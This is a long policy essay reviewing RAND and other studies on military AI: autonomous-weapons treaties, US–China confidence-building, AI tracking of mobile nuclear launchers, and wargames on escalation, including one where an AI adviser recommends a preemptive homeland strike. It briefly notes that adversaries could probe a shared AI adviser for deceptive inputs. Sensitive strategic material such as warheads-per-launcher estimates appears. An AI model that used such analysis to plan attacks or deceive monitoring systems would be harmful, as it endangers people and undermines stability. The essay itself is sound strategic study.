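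Morgan and colleagues could not tell whether China was sincere or wanted credit for supporting arms control while making it ineffective. They still concluded that the United States might gain by supporting the proposal. American rules were already stricter, so the ban would add few restrictions. China had almost no process for checking whether new weapons were legal, and a treaty might force it to create one. The researchers suggested that American negotiators should remove from the definition the requirement that the weapon learns. They called this "narrowing" the definition, although it would bring more weapons under the ban.

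The idea depends on whether China keeps its promises. China never joined the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and it openly makes both. After signing the protocol on blinding lasers, it stopped producing a laser designed to blind permanently, but Chinese developers then made several that reportedly blind people temporarily. Morgan and colleagues infer from this, and from China's patchy record on chemical and biological weapons, that China shows more restraint where it has signed a treaty. That is some evidence that treaties work, but China may just sign the ones that cover weapons it can do without. Limits on autonomy would also be harder to verify than limits on lasers, because a software change could turn a legal weapon into an illegal one.

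The report's final recommendations advise the Air Force and its partners only to follow the Geneva talks and study the positions states take there. They do not include support for a Chinese-style ban.

### The supposed ethics gap

Fear of an "ethics gap" between the United States and its rivals prompted the study, but Morgan and colleagues "did not uncover specific exploitable weaknesses" of this kind in any of the three countries. They concluded that China and Russia did not seem to share American ethical concerns.

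Those findings are compatible because countries with different values can still build similar weapons. American policy allowed autonomous weapons, but American commanders avoided offensive ones, largely because they didn't trust them. Chinese and Russian leaders wanted tight central control. In 2018, all three countries therefore had practical reasons to keep people in charge of most attacks. Those reasons weaken as the machines improve, and the difference in values might begin to matter if a fully autonomous weapon became reliable enough for commanders to trust.

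The finding also depends on how reliable the documents are, and peacetime documents are a poor guide to wartime behaviour. Morgan and colleagues themselves expected Russian concerns about autonomy to vanish if Moscow believed its survival was at stake.

One firm's refusal has not left the Pentagon without suppliers, even during its dispute with Anthropic, so industry may be less of an American weakness than Google's withdrawal from Project Maven might suggest. The team did find it hard to imagine a large Chinese AI firm refusing an important military contract.

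### Competing and cooperating at once

Two of the report's recommendations are in tension. The first is that the United States "must stay at the forefront" of military AI, because declining to compete would "cede the field". The second is that it should explore confidence-building measures with China and Russia. These are steps short of a treaty that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The suggested subjects include safety standards, testing, and keeping the technology away from terrorists and criminals.

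Morgan and colleagues also warn of a "race to the bottom", in which states that fear falling behind rush AI into service before it is safe. An American drive to stay ahead would increase that fear in Beijing and Moscow. They say the United States should compete "with all necessary precautions". That works when precautions take little time, but it doesn't help much when a rival is about to field a new weapon and the American version needs another year of testing.

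Some measures fit both recommendations better than others. Two countries can share a hotline for accidents and still compete, because it doesn't slow either of them down. A shared promise to keep humans in the loop is more fragile, because the report says that US forces should be able to match an enemy that starts using fully autonomous weapons. An American commander might have to judge from how fast the enemy's drones react whether they are fully autonomous, and a wrong guess could cause the escalation that the promise was meant to prevent.

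Recent arguments about advanced AI in general face the same difficulty. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026) adds in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that each side must be confident enough that the other is also constrained. The claims are compatible because both countries may be better off if both hold back, but either would be foolish to do so alone.

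In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026), former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo argues, much as the 2020 report does, that the United States should "outcompete" China on the technology and work with it on the risks. A broader RAND study of relations with Beijing and Moscow, however, found few openings for cooperation and recommended limiting it to making competition "safer". That aim is more modest than restraint, but it is compatible with trying to stay ahead.

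### The 2018 forecasts in late 2026

The 2020 report predicted that a treaty banning or regulating autonomous weapons was unlikely to come soon. At the time, 26 states supported a ban, but most of them had little advanced AI, and the major military powers saw too much value in the technology to join them.

That forecast has held up well. Governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules only on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even if the experts meet their deadline, the text will arrive a decade after the study ended.

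Morgan and colleagues' other prediction, about the pace of AI progress, is harder to assess. They considered rapid progress, a long stall and a steady advance, and thought the steady advance most likely. They expected it to leave time for safeguards "if U.S. leaders are proactive". AI has advanced faster than that. The team had set artificial general intelligence (AGI) aside as too distant, but by April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, were advising the United States on how to avoid disaster on the way to AGI.

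Armed forces may still have moved slowly enough for part of the forecast to hold. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the prospects for agreements depend on how fast militaries can absorb AI, and that this takes years. Training and doctrine have to change along with the software. The argument is persuasive for nuclear forces, but less so for drones and data analysis, where Maven went from launch to operational use in half a year. The Pentagon is also reorganising around the technology. According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a memo of 30 November calls for a new command to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts and begin operating by 1 October 2027. The plan suggests that drones are no longer a minor concern, but it isn't proof that the old caution about autonomy has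 gone, because many drones have human pilots on the ground.

Governments had time to set up safeguards but were slow to do so. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next substantial step came in September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited the White House. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the American account of the visit announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with an exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account said that AI "must be kept under human control".

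None of this limits what either country can build or provides for enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore treats it as confidence-building rather than arms control, similar to what Morgan and colleagues recommended. An incident channel is most useful when a government knows its own system has malfunctioned and is willing to admit it to a rival. It is less useful when a system works as intended and the other side mistakes its actions for an attack.

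There has been much less progress with Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House still thinks AI could offer one of the better opportunities to reduce nuclear risk. Much of the technology is commercial, so its standards and testing practices are already partly public, and governments can refer to them in an agreement without exposing secret programmes.

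### Later RAND strategies

More recent work proposes ways to compete without making a race more dangerous. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a chapter that RAND posted on its website, Black (2026) recommends combining hard and soft power to manage competition and avoid unintended escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Other RAND researchers argue that some US–China cooperation would help both countries avoid an unwanted war but won't happen without deliberate diplomacy.

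Frelinger and Mueller offer a plan that depends less on Chinese cooperation. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each country may believe that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their "Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win or slow the race. A country that can survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic about coming second. The strategy is modelled on the Cold War, when strategic developments helped to stabilise the nuclear rivalry.

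The Air Force probably did not commission this paper. A related RAND publication lists both authors among colleagues at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which is part of the Global and Emerging Risks division, separate from Project AIR FORCE. RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts pay for the centre's work, and its donors include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Longview.

Rideout eases the conflict in the 2018 advice because it replaces the goal of staying ahead with the goal of surviving whatever happens. Another advantage is that the United States could start without waiting for an agreement. But it still calls for new military capabilities, and China can't be sure that they are only for defence. A Chinese planner who learned that the United States was working on ways to defeat China's AI-enabled forces might reasonably respond by building more of those forces.

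## What wargames and strategic analysis show about escalation

In a crisis, leaders may have only minutes to work out what a rival is doing and how to respond. RAND's researchers have used workshops, strategic analysis and wargames to study whether AI would make such crises more dangerous. All of their evidence is indirect, because there has never been a nuclear exchange.

### How a small clash could grow

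Suppose two countries claim the same reef. A government that might negotiate rather than risk sailors may be willing to send uncrewed boats. The other side may be quicker to sink them because nobody is on board. The two countries are now exchanging fire, which neither would have risked with crewed ships. But a government that has lost only a machine has less reason to retaliate, so uncrewed weapons could cause more clashes while making each one easier to stop.

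Fast, automated exchanges of fire are harder to stop. If both sides have set their boats to return fire automatically, the boats may exchange dozens of shots before either government hears about the first. By then it is hard to establish whether the first shot was a malfunction, and both governments have losses to answer for. Still, speed alone doesn't turn a skirmish into a war. The boats can attack only the targets their commanders have allowed, and somebody still has to decide to bomb a port. The danger is greatest when leaders have given machines wide authority in advance, or when they think they must decide as fast as the machines act.

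Morgan and colleagues wrote a scenario about that second kind of pressure for their expert interviews. The United States is fighting a limited war over several disputed islands, and enemy air defences are destroying many of its aircraft. American leaders let long-range missiles fire automatically whenever an AI system locates a targeting radar and determines that the enemy is about to launch. The air battle turns in America's favour. The same AI system then predicts that the enemy, advised by its own AI, will soon attack every US airbase and carrier group in the region, and recommends a major preemptive attack on airbases and missile command centres in the enemy's homeland.

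A human makes that last decision, but this helps less than it might seem. The system has performed very well in tests, and a president who ignores it could lose the carriers. No one can check its forecast against past wars with this enemy, especially since the forecast depends on what the enemy's own system will advise. If the Americans prepare to strike, that system may detect the preparations and recommend striking first, which would make the original forecast come true.

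Even if the forecast is correct, the advice could still be bad, because attacking the homeland would certainly widen the war and waiting might not. If the command centres also control nuclear missiles, the enemy might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear first strike. The scenario is a thought experiment, and the team did not code or statistically analyse the experts' responses, so it doesn't show how often an AI would give such advice. It does show that requiring human approval is weak protection when the human has little time and no independent way to judge the recommendation.

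### Finding and destroying missile launchers

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) looks ahead to 2040. It draws on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from AI research, nuclear security, industry and government. RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security conducted the study with funding from donations and RAND's own income, so it was not an Air Force study.

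The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely damage nuclear stability, but disagreed about how. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that AI could let a state track and target its enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that learn to make convincing fakes, disagreed because the state being watched could use similar methods to fool the tracking software.

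Russia and China keep many of their nuclear missiles on vehicles because accurate weapons can destroy fixed silos. To disarm such a force, an attacker has to find the launchers and hit them before they move. AI could help a great deal with finding them by combining data from many sensors, but it does much less to shorten the time a weapon spends in flight.

Flight time matters so much because a mobile launcher can keep moving while the weapon is on its way. A launcher driving at 50 km/h can be anywhere within about 8 km of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of more than 200 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is less than 9 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so a weapon that arrives in a fifth of the time has a twenty-fifth of the area to cover.

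RAND's own model, which Geist and Lohn report, reached results of this kind:

| Weapon | Number needed for one mobile launcher |
|---|---|
| 475-kiloton warhead on a Trident II missile, ten-minute flight | 3 |
| 100-kiloton warhead | 5 |
| Nuclear cruise missile fired from nearby | 1 or 2 |

Even conventional weapons might work against the launchers if fired from very close range, with flight times of a few minutes. This makes the threat more credible, since a government could threaten a conventional strike where a nuclear threat would seem like a bluff. But the attacker would have to move its forces close to the launchers, and the other side would be extremely alarmed. The attacker would also have only minutes in which the strike could succeed, so it would be under pressure to act quickly.

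Such weapons need to be close to mobile launchers, which offers some hope for arms control. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep them a certain distance away. Inspectors can count ships and missile batteries much more easily than they can tell what a targeting program can do. Participants in the third workshop suggested a similar approach for wartime, attacking the sensors and communications that the AI depends on rather than the AI itself.

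### When a false belief is enough

A government feels "use-or-lose" pressure when it believes its rival can find its launchers, so even a tracking system that doesn't work can create that pressure. Geist and Lohn add that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works. A country with no hope of saving its missiles may give in, but a country that expects to lose most of them can still fire and has a reason to do so quickly.

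There is much better evidence that Russia fears an American first strike than that such a strike would work. Geist and Lohn describe a long debate in Russian military journals about whether the United States could destroy Russia's nuclear forces. Russia responded by developing new weapons, including Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would find its own way past American defences and destroy coastal targets after an attack on Russia. It also developed the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that would probably not survive an attack without active defences, so Russia would be under pressure to launch it while American missiles were still on their way.

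These choices are less immediately dangerous than a preemptive strike, but they make a later mistake more damaging. Geist and Lohn distinguish stability against a surprise attack from stability during a crisis, and measures that strengthen one can weaken the other. Automatic retaliation, for example, is a good deterrent to a surprise attack, but in a crisis it could turn a false alarm into a nuclear war. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", but seems to have chosen a version called Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to commanders in the field and keep a human in the loop.

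### AI that helps to prevent war

The workshops also produced a case for optimism. Better early-warning systems would produce fewer false alarms, so leaders would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. Better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, and allies who could see that no attack was coming might need less reassurance. The United States could then keep a smaller arsenal, which would reassure its rivals.

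Geist and Lohn say this would require all sides to have equally good intelligence, because the weaker side would otherwise feel more exposed than before. All sides would also need peaceful intentions and justified confidence in the systems. An aggressor that could predict its opponent's reactions might take more risks, because uncertainty now helps restrain it.

The most ambitious proposal was for a state to share its AI adviser with its enemy. If both governments knew what the system would recommend in response to each move, they would be much less likely to misjudge each other. The obvious objection is that the enemy could go right up to the point at which the system advises retaliation, or look for inputs that deceive it, such as a pattern of missile launches that it classes as harmless. Geist and Lohn reply that designers should assume an enemy will get hold of the algorithm anyway, so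 any system fit for use should be safe to share. That is a good standard for testing, but I would not expect a government to share its system voluntarily, because doing so would also reveal how the government thinks.

The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI gains a new ability, before people have learned its limits. Geist and Lohn thought an AI might play parts of military wargames at superhuman levels by 2040, and that commanders would then trust its advice as much as a human's. In 2024, researchers were already using AI systems to advise a simulated US government, so the riskiest period may come well before 2040.

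### Several technologies at once

*Disrupting Deterrence* (Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, 2022) examined eight emerging technologies, including automation, drones and hypersonic weapons. The Air Force's Strategic Deterrence and Nuclear Integration Office commissioned the work, and Project AIR FORCE's Strategy and Doctrine Program carried it out. The team finished in September 2020 and did not revise the text after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

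Mazarr and colleagues found that a single technology rarely causes deterrence to fail, and that combinations of technologies are more dangerous. An aggressor might use cyberattacks, disinformation and drones together to paralyse a whole society, believing that it could take what it wanted before the defender recovered. They thought technology posed a realistic threat to the effectiveness of American deterrence mainly in Taiwan and the South China Sea. They also saw "very significant risks" to stability where several automated systems interact.

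This weakens the simplest version of the argument about missile launchers, in which one breakthrough in detection leads to a first strike. But the worry remains, because an attacker would combine detection software with drones and fast missiles anyway. The study rests on literature and expert reasoning, and it says that no assessment of such complicated causes can be definitive. Its first recommendation is that the Air Force understand how rivals perceive a technology before studying the technology itself.

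One of the four competitions in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) is between hiding and finding. The RAND study advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". (Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how.) Investing in deception makes sense only if forces can still fool an enemy's sensors, so the advice fits the view of the sceptical group in 2017. It is also mildly good news for nuclear stability, because decoys that protect a tank battalion might also protect a missile launcher.

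Some people now fear a rival's AI itself more than its ability to find missiles. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds much hype in such claims. Her example is Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's idea that the prospect of a rival's superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. Hype can still influence decisions. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after the development of an artificial general intelligence. Participants who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

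### What players did in wargames

RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame about a conventional conflict. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, report that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve.

That kind of signal is easy to misread. Increasing a weapon's autonomy can signal to an enemy that an attack will meet an immediate response, much as putting troops on alert does. But the enemy may not notice the change, and its machines may not interpret it correctly. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. For example, a targeting program might classify a ship that turns away to show restraint as moving into a better firing position.

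The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that an enemy who kills a crew can expect retaliation. Yet replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally's security. Both findings can be true if allies care mostly about how much force is present, while enemies care about what will happen if they attack it.

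A single game can show that a chain of events is possible and reveal problems that planners had missed, but it can't show how likely the events are. The organisers decide how fast the machines react and what they may attack, so some of the escalation may come from the rules. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that they give players a strong bias toward action. People who have given up a day to play a crisis game usually want something to happen, even where real leaders could wait.

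A stronger design compares groups that differ in only one respect. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the games, in which players with at least ten years of national security experience had different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI. If researchers run enough games, they can attribute a difference between the groups to that information.

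Other researchers have used AI as a player in wargames. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, a human team and an AI each acted as the US National Security Council during a Taiwan Strait crisis. The humans consistently raised the stakes and signalled that they were willing to confront China directly. The AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. Its priorities changed little, while the humans shifted their attention from immediate provocations to long-term strategy.

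The result counts against the assumption that an AI adviser would always be more warlike than humans. But it comes from one game with a 2024 system, which much more capable models have since replaced. The human team may also have been more aggressive than real officials, because wargames are biased toward action. Caution isn't always safer either, because a rival may take it for weakness. Jaffer and Jones, who wrote the report, raise concerns about the AI's reliability and call for more games.

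It is also unclear from the game whether the AI's restraint came from the model or from its instructions. An AI told to protect American forces might behave very differently from one told to avoid war. Researchers could separate the two by giving one model many sets of instructions, and then giving the same instructions to many models. This would be far cheaper than assembling experts for hundreds of games.

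### Should US forces match an enemy's full autonomy?

Morgan and colleagues advise that a human approve each use of lethal force in most cases. But they write that if an enemy begins using fully autonomous weapons, "U.S. forces should be able to match this escalation" within the law of armed conflict.

Another interview scenario presents a case for letting robots fire without human permission. An enemy invades an allied country with armed ground robots that fire by themselves. The American robots need human permission, so they respond more slowly, and American forces are suffering significant damage. A software change would remove the delay. A commander who refuses it may be accepting the deaths of soldiers, and perhaps the defeat of an ally, to preserve a rule the enemy has already abandoned.

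Researchers can test how much of a disadvantage the delay is. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. The games were fights between companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers or more. A game of that size can help show whether autonomy wins a firefight, but not whether the losing government would respond by widening the war. An army that relied only on such games would see the benefits of matching the enemy but miss this risk, which is the main one.

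That risk grows when both sides remove human approval. If one side keeps it, a person can still decide not to fire. Morgan and colleagues try to limit the danger by requiring override controls on every weapon so that operators can intervene promptly. This conflicts with their definition, under which a weapon that an operator can stop is not fully autonomous. An override also needs a working radio link, and jammed communications are one of the main reasons for wanting full autonomy.

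A third scenario from the interviews suggests a better rule. It gives American drones a "Protect Mode", in which they fire by themselves only at enemy drones that come too close to what they are guarding, and a "Destroy Mode", in which they hunt enemy drones across a whole area. Protect Mode gives soldiers much of the benefit with less risk of escalation, because an enemy can avoid a fight by staying away. Survey respondents were also comfortable with this kind of defence, giving an average rating of 4.13 out of 5 to using a drone swarm to protect US soldiers from an attacking swarm.

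The experts were less sure that defence is a separate category. Three interviewees said defensive systems concerned them less, but four said there was no clear line between defensive and offensive uses. A drone in Protect Mode that escorts a bomber over enemy territory is helping with an attack, so the rule would have to limit where drones may go as well as when they may fire.

The case for matching is much weaker for weapons that search enemy territory. In the island scenario, autonomous anti-radar missiles protected American pilots and turned the air battle in their favor. But this success gave the enemy a reason to attack American bases, and the AI adviser recommended strikes on the enemy's homeland in response to that threat.
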